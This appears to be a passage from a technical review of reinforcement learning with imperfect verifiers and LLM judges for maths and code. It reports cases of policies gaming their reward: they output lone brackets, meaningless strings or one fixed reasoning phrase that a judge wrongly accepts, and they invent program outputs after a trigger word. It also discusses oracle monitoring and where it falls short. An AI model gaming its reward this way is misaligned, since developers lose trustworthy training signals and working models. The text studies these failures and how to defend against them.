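The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours false positives over correct ones. For example, an update that teaches the policy to stop writing sooner might help it finish correct solutions but help it even more to produce empty boxes.

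Accuracy doesn't always fall as $q$ grows, because total acceptance may rise fast enough to compensate. Moya and colleagues simulated policies with different starting values of $q$ on small artificial problems. Accuracy rose along with reward when $q$ started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

### Three runs with a fine-tuned judge

While training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, Huang and colleagues saw it exploit R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a judge they had fine-tuned themselves. The judge again rechecked only answers that Math-Verify had rejected. This setup does not protect against empty or meaningless outputs, because Math-Verify rejects them all and the judge then rechecks them.

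To follow the run, the researchers also computed an oracle reward, a more trusted grade that they did not train on. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training problems, had the policy answer them and graded the answers with GPT-4o. The run developed as follows:

1. For about 450 steps, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward.
2. The training reward then rose sharply without a matching rise in the oracle reward.
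3. Most of the outputs that fooled the judge were single symbols, such as an opening bracket, or long strings of meaningless characters.
4. Towards the end, the oracle reward fell steeply and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed.

The same judge failed on two other datasets. The table compares benchmark scores at the best checkpoint for this judge, for Math-Verify alone, and for judges that the policy did not exploit.

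| Training data | Training reward left the oracle | Math-Verify alone | With the exploited judge | With a judge that the policy did not exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | about step 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | about step 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | about step 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

These scores understate the damage because they come from the best checkpoints, and the final models were worse. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, even the best checkpoint answered one fewer GPQA-Diamond question correctly than the untrained model. Part of the loss may come from lost training time. The Skywork-OR1 runs lasted 700 steps, and a policy that starts to exploit its judge at step 400 has fewer useful steps for learning mathematics.

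The exploit appeared earliest on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify's recall is lowest. That would fit the earlier table, because a policy that gets little reward for honest answers gives up less reward by writing a symbol instead. But with one run on each dataset, the order could also be chance.

### A policy that wrote one phrase

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues describe a more complete collapse, which prompted their tests of empty outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 web questions from WebInstructSub, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not need to compare rollouts for the same problem, and took four samples per question.

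During the run, the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26 per cent of them with the same short phrase, which introduces a line of thought but has nothing after it. Another 3 per cent of its outputs were a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90 per cent of the policy's outputs.

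At that acceptance rate, the phrase earned more reward on average than an honest attempt at any question the policy could solve less than nine times in ten. The training objective penalized moving away from the starting model, but too weakly to prevent the collapse. Huang and colleagues used no such penalty, so neither experiment shows whether a strong one would have helped.

### Runs that stayed healthy

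Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepScaleR experiment with xVerify-3B, which had accepted almost none of their test outputs. The table shows some of the checkpoints they report.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2% |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2% |
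| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7% |

The gap never exceeded 0.004, or four answers in 1,000, and did not tend to grow. The last reported checkpoint is only 100 steps past the point where the policy began to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier, so a later exploit is possible. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the gap, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the researchers don't give results on the other five benchmarks for this run. The final AIME score of 21.7 per cent is the highest among their DeepScaleR runs, but the run with the prompted judge reached 20.4 per cent.

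General-Verifier and the prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also stayed close to the oracle on DeepScaleR. These results are more surprising because both judges had accepted many meaningless outputs in the static tests, which use a fixed set of outputs.

### What static tests can predict

A static test would have given a clear warning before Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. When they later tested the same judge on the phrase that had taken over the policy, it accepted the phrase on 67 to 91 per cent of problems, depending on the dataset. xVerify-3B also fits this pattern, since it did well in the static test and training with it did not collapse.

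The training results for the other judges don't match the static rates. The prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted random characters on 20.8 per cent of problems, about twice as often as R1-Distill-Verifier (10.6 per cent). It accepted single symbols on 23.6 per cent of problems, nearly as often as R1-Distill-Verifier (29.5 per cent). Yet the policy learned to write symbols and random characters only when R1-Distill-Verifier was the judge.

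Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the prompted judge, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same policy wrote these outputs when it trained against R1-Distill-Verifier, and writing a lone bracket takes no skill. Chance probably also played a part. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH, mostly into empty outputs, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. Each of Huang and colleagues' results comes from a single run, so a second run with General-Verifier or the prompted judge might have ended differently. R1-Distill-Verifier may also have been especially likely to accept the particular symbol that the policy tried, which the averages would not show.

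The outcome also depends on the training data. With General-Verifier as the reward, training remained stable on DeepScaleR, but when Aggarwal and colleagues used it on complicated mathematical objects, the policy's AIME accuracy fell almost to zero.

Good results on static tests can also be misleading. Gupta and Joshi mention a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, that withstood attacks designed with access to its gradients, but a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it.

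Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A static test measures how often a judge accepts a given output, but not how often the policy writes that output or on which problems. A high false-positive rate is a good reason to avoid a judge, but it doesn't prove that a particular run will fail. A low rate applies only to the outputs tested. Developers could get a better estimate by sampling rollouts from the policy and reading those that the judge accepts and the rules reject.

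### Monitoring with an oracle

Using an oracle reward to monitor training takes far fewer oracle verdicts than using it as the training signal. With Huang and colleagues' batch size, 50 training steps produce 409,600 rollouts, so a developer who grades 1,000 answers with the oracle every 50 steps needs about one oracle verdict for every 410 training verdicts.

A developer can't find an exploit early by checking a sample of 1,000 answers. If one rollout in 1,000 contains the trigger, the sample will contain about one example, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary grading error. By the time the gap is obvious, the policy may already be writing the trigger on many problems. On WebInstruct-Verified, the gap reached about 0.2, or 200 answers in 1,000. Monitoring still lets a developer stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint, which saves the remaining computation but doesn't repair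 the judge.

The gap between the two rewards is also a net figure, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. In a sample of 1,000 answers, if the judge accepts 30 that the oracle rejects and rejects 28 that the oracle accepts, the gap is only 0.002. It is safer to count the two kinds of disagreement separately and to read the answers that only the judge accepts.

The oracle can also be wrong. The oracle reward fell in Huang and colleagues' runs, which shows that GPT-4o was not fooled by the symbols and random characters. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o accepted one reasoning opener on more than half of the GSM8K problems. If a policy had drifted towards that opener, the training reward and the oracle reward might both have risen. Gupta and Joshi report this in creative writing, where policies trained against reasoning judges produced text that also fooled the stronger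 judge meant to check them.

Some signs of collapse can be detected without an oracle. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy gave short responses and had moved far from the starting model. Response length is an unreliable sign, however, because some of the outputs that fooled R1-Distill-Verifier were long strings of random characters.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that cleverer analysis of the training logs can't, in general, remove the need for the oracle. The logs they consider include every problem, response, verdict and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts.

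The proof compares two cases. In one, every answer the checker accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The problems, checker, starting policy and random choices are the same in both, so the policy writes the same first response, receives the same verdict and is updated in the same way. The same holds at every later step, so the two training records are identical. An alarm that uses only the training record must therefore go off in both cases or in neither.

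Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify them. Moya and colleagues show that for any method and any accepted answer, there is a case consistent with the record in which the method mislabels that answer at least half the time. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer false positives without also reducing correct answers, because two cases can both fit the record while swapping which accepted answers are correct and which are wrong. This also applies to penalties for moving away from the starting model, because they use only the policy and the checker.

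The theorem covers only guarantees that hold in every case consistent with the verdicts, and a developer can usually rule out many of those cases. In Huang and colleagues' run, for example, a developer could have spotted the exploit by reading a few outputs, because a lone bracket can't answer an arithmetic question. The theorem matters more for false positives that look like real answers, such as a long formula with one wrong sign. Finding those requires another source of information about correctness, such as a person or a stronger model that compares the formula with the reference again.

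### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues obtain this information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. They then change the direction of training. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $g$ the gradient of the expected reward and $p_A$ the probability that the policy produces a false positive that an audit has identified. The corrected training follows

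$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = g - \lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_A$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $I$ is the identity matrix. Subtracting $\nabla p_A$ alone would make the known false positives less likely, but it could also make correct answers less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. The bracket removes the part of the correction that lies along $g$. At that moment, the correction then leaves the growth of total acceptance unchanged, so any probability that it takes from false positives goes to correct answers.

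The guarantee requires correct labels and a $\lambda$ large enough to outweigh the pull of the reward. The audits must also cover all the false positives that the policy still produces, though auditing only some can work if the correction they give points in a similar enough direction. The argument again assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer, which no judge discussed so far does.

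Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker graded only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint produced a false positive. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent false positives and 40 per cent rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

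| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, so the training reward looked almost perfect. The experiment shows that the correction can work with ordinary, imprecise updates. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers planted one simple false positive, taught it to the model beforehand and had perfect labels for the audits. The checker was rule-based, so the method remains untested against a language-model judge.

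Another obstacle is the number of oracle verdicts that auditing requires. In Huang and colleagues' healthy run with xVerify-3B, the checker accepted about 55 per cent of answers late in training. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would take about 1,100 oracle verdicts at every step, more than Huang and colleagues used at a whole checkpoint.

### Changing the reward or the judge during training

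A simpler approach is to let an oracle supply the reward on some steps. In a controlled experiment, Gupta and Joshi found that using the oracle on every tenth step delayed training progress instead of letting it plateau permanently. Preventing a full collapse required the oracle on every second step, which would save only half of the oracle calls, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

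Developers can also repair the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, training the judge further on failures found by a search prevented collapse, but a new search still found outputs that the repaired judge wrongly accepted. They count only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

*Cooper* (2025) describes a method that keeps training the judge alongside the policy. It uses answers that pass a rule-based checker as reliable examples of correct ones, pairs them with wrong answers and updates the judge on these pairs. The rules give the judge information that its own verdicts lack, so Moya and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out.

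How well the approach works depends on the examples. The rules can't supply correct answers in notation they reject, which are the answers developers most need a judge for. The wrong answers in the pairs may also look like ordinary mistakes. The judge could then get better at spotting wrong numbers but still accept a bracket as an answer, unless the developer adds outputs the policy has learned to write.

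## How the rate and the pattern of checker errors shape learning

No checker is perfect, so developers need to know which errors prevent a policy from improving. A simple model predicts that the policy will improve as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. This holds fairly well for random errors but fails for errors the policy can learn to cause, such as a judge accepting a lone bracket as an answer.

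### One number for a checker

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If $r^*$ is the true reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $\tilde r$ is the reward that the checker gives, a correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

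GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. This removes the first term, because it is the same for every rollout. What remains is the true signal multiplied by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. If the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, $J$ is negative.

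Two checkers with different error rates can have the same $J$. A strict rule that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 14 per cent of correct ones has $J = 1 - 0 - 0.14 = 0.86$. A lenient judge that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 4 per cent of correct ones has $J = 1 - 0.10 - 0.04 = 0.86$.

They still train a policy differently, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with this division, the average advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards on that problem. The table gives this gap for large groups.

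| Share of rollouts that are correct | Perfect checker | Strict rule | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.07 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.06 | 2.59 |

On hard problems, the strict rule gives a clearer signal because nearly half of the answers the lenient judge accepts are wrong. On easy problems, the judge does better because more than half of the answers the strict rule rejects are correct.

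### Random errors

Rad and colleagues turn $J$ into a prediction about a whole training run. Let $w$ be the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, $w$ changes according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. At zero the policy only drifts. Above zero, more errors mean slower learning but the same final result, so Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the rate of learning and not its fate.

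To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
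| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction but not at the predicted speed. It should fall much more slowly at a $J$ of −0.1 than it rises at a $J$ of 0.3, yet the policy collapsed within the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies write longer responses, which the training program cuts off and scores as 0. Some of those responses would have been correct, so the actual $J$ may have been lower than planned.

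The experiment is also too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. The theory predicts this only when training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower $J$ weakens the effect of the reward, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training runs.

At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues say this supports their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of what they found. The gap $J/\sigma$ explains the result better. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8 per cent of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. The difference is smaller in the groups of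 eight that they used, but it goes in the same direction. The extra harm from false positives may therefore apply mainly to hard problems.

A larger comparison doesn't establish whether false positives or false negatives harm learning more. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a policy on a coding task with 25 combinations of the two error rates. These include ten pairs in which the two rates are swapped. The run with more false negatives reached the higher peak reward in six pairs and the lower one in three, with one tie. The researchers warn against concluding that false negatives are generally preferable, because they used only one random seed per setting and swapping the two rates barely changes GRPO's advantages in their setup.

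### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Under the model's assumptions, chance determines which wrong answers the checker accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors random in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on what the policy writes. The numerical tolerance in Xin's audit causes systematic errors because it lets off-by-one answers through only when the reference answer is large.

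Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, which started at a reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with the perfect checker. Their results fall into three groups:

- Random errors, and false negatives for one answer format, mostly delayed learning.
- A checker that accepted roughly correct sums led to a plateau. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all rewards were equal and training stalled.
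- A checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word led to a plateau or to a collapse, depending on the word.

Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's final accuracy was 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker, 64.3 per cent when the word "Certainly" triggered acceptance, and 0.6 per cent when "python" did.

The words led to different results because each was followed by a different kind of answer. A policy that opened with "Certainly" did the arithmetic as before. One that opened with "python" wrote a short program and made up its output without running it, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above.

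Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity that they call the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. If $n$ responses contain the trigger, and a perfect checker would have given them the advantages $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is their average:

$$C(t) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$ $C(t)$ is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than other responses to the same problems. The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers, using one training run for each, and found this pattern:

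| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare at the start | Spreads along with correct answers, then plateau | Usually fades without doing harm |

A trigger must also work reliably. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy didn't exploit one that worked only half the time.

The "python" run shows that $J$ does not capture which wrong answers the checker rewards. The checker accepted every correct answer, so $\rho^-$ was zero and $J$ equalled $1-\rho^+$, which can never be negative. If the trigger, the word "python", appeared in 5 per cent of wrong answers at first, $J$ would have started at 0.95. As the trigger spread, $J$ could fall only to zero, so the model predicts that learning would slow down and stop but not reverse. Rad and colleagues say their equation still gives the direction of learning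 when error rates change during training. It failed here because wrong answers did not all have the same chance of reward. Those with the trigger always earned 1 and the others always earned 0, while an honest attempt earned only about 0.2 on average at the start.

A checker with fewer false positives can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted roughly correct sums and removed half of its range, so that it accepted errors only above the true answer or only below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policies did worse, especially OLMo. For example, with a tolerance of 10 per cent and a true answer of 80, the original checker accepts anything from 72 to 88, so a policy that gives inexact answers is rewarded most often if they centre on 80. If the checker accepts only 80 to 88, the policy is rewarded most often if its answers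 centre on 84, which is wrong.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, both policies got around the rule and then improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector.

With a word trigger, occasional use of an oracle can make a run succeed even if the policy keeps using the word. Once every response contains the word, the faulty checker accepts them all, so every advantage on its steps is zero. Only the oracle's steps then change the policy, and they reward correct arithmetic. In the "python" case, the policy lost its ability to do arithmetic too quickly for rare oracle steps to be enough.

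### Errors that cluster by problem

An average $J$ also does not show how errors are spread across problems. Suppose a rule rejects 14 per cent of correct answers. If the rejections are spread evenly, $J$ is 0.86 on every problem, and longer training can make up for the loss. If the rule instead rejects every correct answer on 14 per cent of the problems and none on the rest, the average is the same, but $J$ is zero on the affected problems and the policy never learns from them directly.

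Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for such clustering in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Errors on responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, which reduces the effective number of independent observations per group to

$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

The clustering was strong for roots (0.69), intervals and coordinate lists (0.66) and fractions (0.47), but almost absent for units and percentage signs. This makes sense if some policies write the unit in one response and omit it in the next, whereas the form of a root depends mostly on the problem.

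The correlation of 0.53 is uncertain, partly because differences in difficulty may explain some of it. Xin also calculated it without the human labels collected for another part of the study, and the paper doesn't specify how it identified errors without them. If the method counts some justified rejections as errors, the correlation partly measures which problems the policy can solve.

Clustered errors are sometimes harmless. In about 65 per cent of Xin's groups, all eight responses received the same reward, so these groups gave no training signal. If a random error changes one verdict in such a group, the affected response gets an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65. If the error changes all eight verdicts, the rewards are still equal and the group still gives no training signal.

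This may explain a result from Plesner and colleagues that is the opposite of what $J$ predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the rewards of up to 15 per cent of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping the rewards of only 10 per cent of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although $J$ was higher (0.8, compared with 0.7 when 15 per cent of groups were flipped).

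### Tolerable and destructive noise

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang reach a much less optimistic conclusion than Plesner and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the different kinds of noise in the two studies. Plesner and colleagues mainly flipped verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. For the affected problems, $J$ is negative because the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts any response that repeats the model's earlier mistake.

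Negative values of $J$ on some problems can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, making $J$ equal to −1 on each. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.9 per cent without noise. A likely reason is that reversed rewards favour all wrong answers to a question equally, and those answers may have little in common. A model's frequent mistakes, however, often come from the same faulty method, so rewarding them on one problem can strengthen the method on others.

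The papers on the two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's policies lost an average of 1.5 points on five mathematics benchmarks when 10 per cent of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. The 1.5-point loss is close to what Plesner and colleagues call good enough, although the comparison is rough because they used a coding task.

Zhu and Kang examined noisy references built from a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4 per cent were correct, because the equivalence check had failed or the original reference was incomplete. Earlier experiments that seemed to show successful learning from entirely wrong answers may therefore have included many correct ones.

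### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a checker errs, they can try to adjust the rewards instead of improving the checker. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction solves the formula for the expected reward for the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. On average, a correct answer receives exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0. The drawback is that dividing by $J$ can make the rewards large. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, they become 6 and −4, so every mistaken verdict has a very large effect.

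The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives an accepted answer the weight $\rho^-$ and a rejected one the weight $\rho^- - 1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. The weight averages zero for a correct answer and $-J$ for a wrong one, so training makes wrong answers less likely, and correct answers become more likely as a result.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rule's rejections to the small judge TinyV. Gupta and Joshi put the sample at about 10 per cent. If $q$ is the share rechecked, $L$ the number of these that the judge accepts and $R$ the number of answers that the rule accepted, the estimate is

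$$\hat\rho^- = \frac{L/q}{L/q + R}$$

Suppose a rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and the judge rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections. If the judge accepts 7, the rule has probably rejected about 70 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 70/470, or 15 per cent. A single estimate from so few answers is imprecise, so Cai and colleagues average over recent steps. If the judge also mistakenly accepts 5 per cent of the 53 wrong answers in the sample, the estimate rises to about 20 per cent. But the judge's verdicts are used only to estimate the rate, so the policy gains little by fooling the judge.

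It is unclear why the corrections help GRPO. The forward weight equals the original reward plus a constant, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. The backward correction also multiplies the reward by $1/J$, but GRPO removes this factor when it divides by the standard deviation. In Cai and colleagues' appendix, the backward correction comes before these steps, so it should leave the advantages almost unchanged. Gupta and Joshi state that both corrections come after normalisation, which would avoid the problem, but the proof in the appendix covers only centring rewards that are already corrected. Egashira and colleagues consider the method effectively a change in the learning rate.

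Gupta and Joshi cite moderate gains with real checkers, 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule alone, compared with 10.8 points when the researchers created false negatives for particular formats. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when it received the true noise rates. The theory would lead us to expect this, since one average rate can't describe a checker that is right on some problems and reliably wrong on others. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit, and an average rate wouldn't identify which accepted answers contain the trigger.

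### Random rewards that improve Qwen models

In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards should achieve nothing, because a checker that accepts answers at random has a $J$ of zero. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

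Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Others argue that the clipping effect is too small to be the cause and that strong models in general can gain from random rewards.

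These results weaken much of the evidence that training tolerates checker errors. Qwen2.5-7B still trained well when researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where $J$ still averages 0.4. A Qwen model that improves on MATH-500 with a poor checker may have learned little from that checker. Researchers can test for this by training the same model with random rewards and comparing the two runs on problems published after the model's training data ends.

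## Combining rules with a model judge, and what it costs

Developers who want both the precision of rules and the recall of a model judge usually combine the two in a cascade. A rule-based checker grades every answer first, and the rollout gets its reward if the checker accepts the answer. If the checker rejects it, a model judge compares the answer with the reference and decides the reward. Huang et al. and Xu et al. both trained policies this way. The rules go first because nearly all of their acceptances are right, while many of their rejections are wrong.

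### The error rates of a cascade

Let $R$ be the rule's recall and $t$ the judge's recall on the correct answers that the rule rejects. A correct answer passes if the rule accepts it, or if the rule rejects it and the judge recovers it:

$$\text{recall} = R + (1-R)\,t$$

Huang and colleagues measured all three quantities for Math-Verify followed by General-Verifier, so their data can test the formula.

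| Dataset | $R$ | $t$ | Predicted recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.951 | 0.93 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.935 | 0.80 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0.953 | 0.89 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.877 | 0.84 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The prediction is slightly too high on Skywork-OR1 for all ten judges that the researchers tested. An $R$ of about 0.855 would match all ten results almost exactly. Math-Verify therefore probably accepted slightly fewer answers in the cascade test than in the test of rules alone, though the paper doesn't mention a difference.

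The formula requires $t$, which can be much lower than the judge's recall on all correct answers. On Skywork-OR1, the prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepts 72 per cent of all correct answers but only 33 per cent of those that Math-Verify rejects. If the two checkers erred independently, the cascade's recall would be about 0.97. Its measured recall is 0.90, because answers that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other.

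For false positives, let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that the rule accepts and $u$ the share of the remaining wrong answers that the judge accepts. The cascade's false positive rate is

$$f + (1-f)\,u$$

Since $f$ is close to zero on ordinary mathematical answers, this nearly equals the judge's own rate. A cascade always accepts at least as many wrong answers as its rule does alone.

The next table averages Huang and colleagues' results over the four datasets. Math-Verify alone has a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 0.929.

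| Judge | Recall, judge alone | Recall, cascade | Precision, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.957 | 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.926 | 0.958 | 0.990 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| General-Verifier | 0.972 | 0.988 | 0.991 |

Running the rule first helps the weakest judge most. Alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rejects many easy pairs and does far worse than Qwen2.5-7B. In the cascade, it never grades the pairs that Math-Verify has already accepted, which raises its recall to the level of Qwen2.5-7B's.

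The cascade's reported precision of over 98 per cent doesn't hold on harder data. On Skywork-OR1, eight of the ten cascades fall below that level, the lowest to 95 per cent. Only the cascade with xVerify-3B keeps Math-Verify's precision of 99 per cent.

### Nearly every wrong answer still reaches the judge

If a share $a$ of the answers is correct and the rule accepts almost no wrong ones, the judge grades a share of about $1 - aR$, where $R$ is the rule's recall. The table uses $R = 0.93$ and 1,000 answers.

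| Correct answers | Calls to the judge | Correct answers among them | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 907 | 7 | 900 |
| 500 | 535 | 35 | 500 |
| 900 | 163 | 63 | 100 |

The rule saves more judge calls as the policy gets stronger. It saves none on a problem that the policy never solves, so the judge has to grade every answer in the group. These are also the problems where an empty box can most easily raise the policy's reward.

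A cascade doesn't block exploitable false positives. R1-Distill-Verifier ran behind Math-Verify in all three runs where the policy learned to exploit it.

The rule gives some indirect protection against empty boxes by making the reward for honest answers more reliable. Suppose four of the other seven rollouts in a group are correct. If the checker accepts all four, an empty box gains on average only if the judge accepts it more than 56 per cent of the time. If a judge working alone wrongly rejects one of the four, the threshold drops to 44 per cent. The protection is weak, and it disappears when none of the policy's answers are correct.

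### TinyV, a judge trained for the second stage

Xu and colleagues designed TinyV to recheck answers that the rule-based Prime Verifier rejects, whereas most trained verifiers learn from a general mixture of answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to read the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and to output only "True" or "False". The prompt includes an explanation of what a false negative is, and the model judges whether the rejection is one.

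The training data came from two sources:

- Real rejections from their audit of Big-Math, with the labels from that audit.
- Synthetic false negatives. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote new versions of correct answers, for example with different LaTeX, a numerical approximation or another algebraic form. Language models then checked that each version was still correct.

The researchers collected 638,000 examples and trained on 159,000, half labelled "True" and half "False". Training a verifier on pairs that a rule rejected should help, because a rule can already match many of the pairs in a training set of ordinary answers.

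The equal split may make TinyV accept too many answers, however, because far fewer than half of the rejected answers to a hard problem are correct. The prompt could add to this bias by framing the task as a search for wrongly rejected answers. The data also contain little that would teach the model to recognise empty output. The synthetic examples are all correct answers, and the real ones come from a fully trained reasoning model, which probably rarely leaves a box empty. That may be why the language-model verifier in Cai and colleagues' case study, which was probably TinyV, accepted an empty box.

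Xu and colleagues also trained TinyV-Think, which writes an analysis before its verdict. Policies trained with either version performed about equally well. The researchers chose the version that gives its verdict directly because it was much faster.

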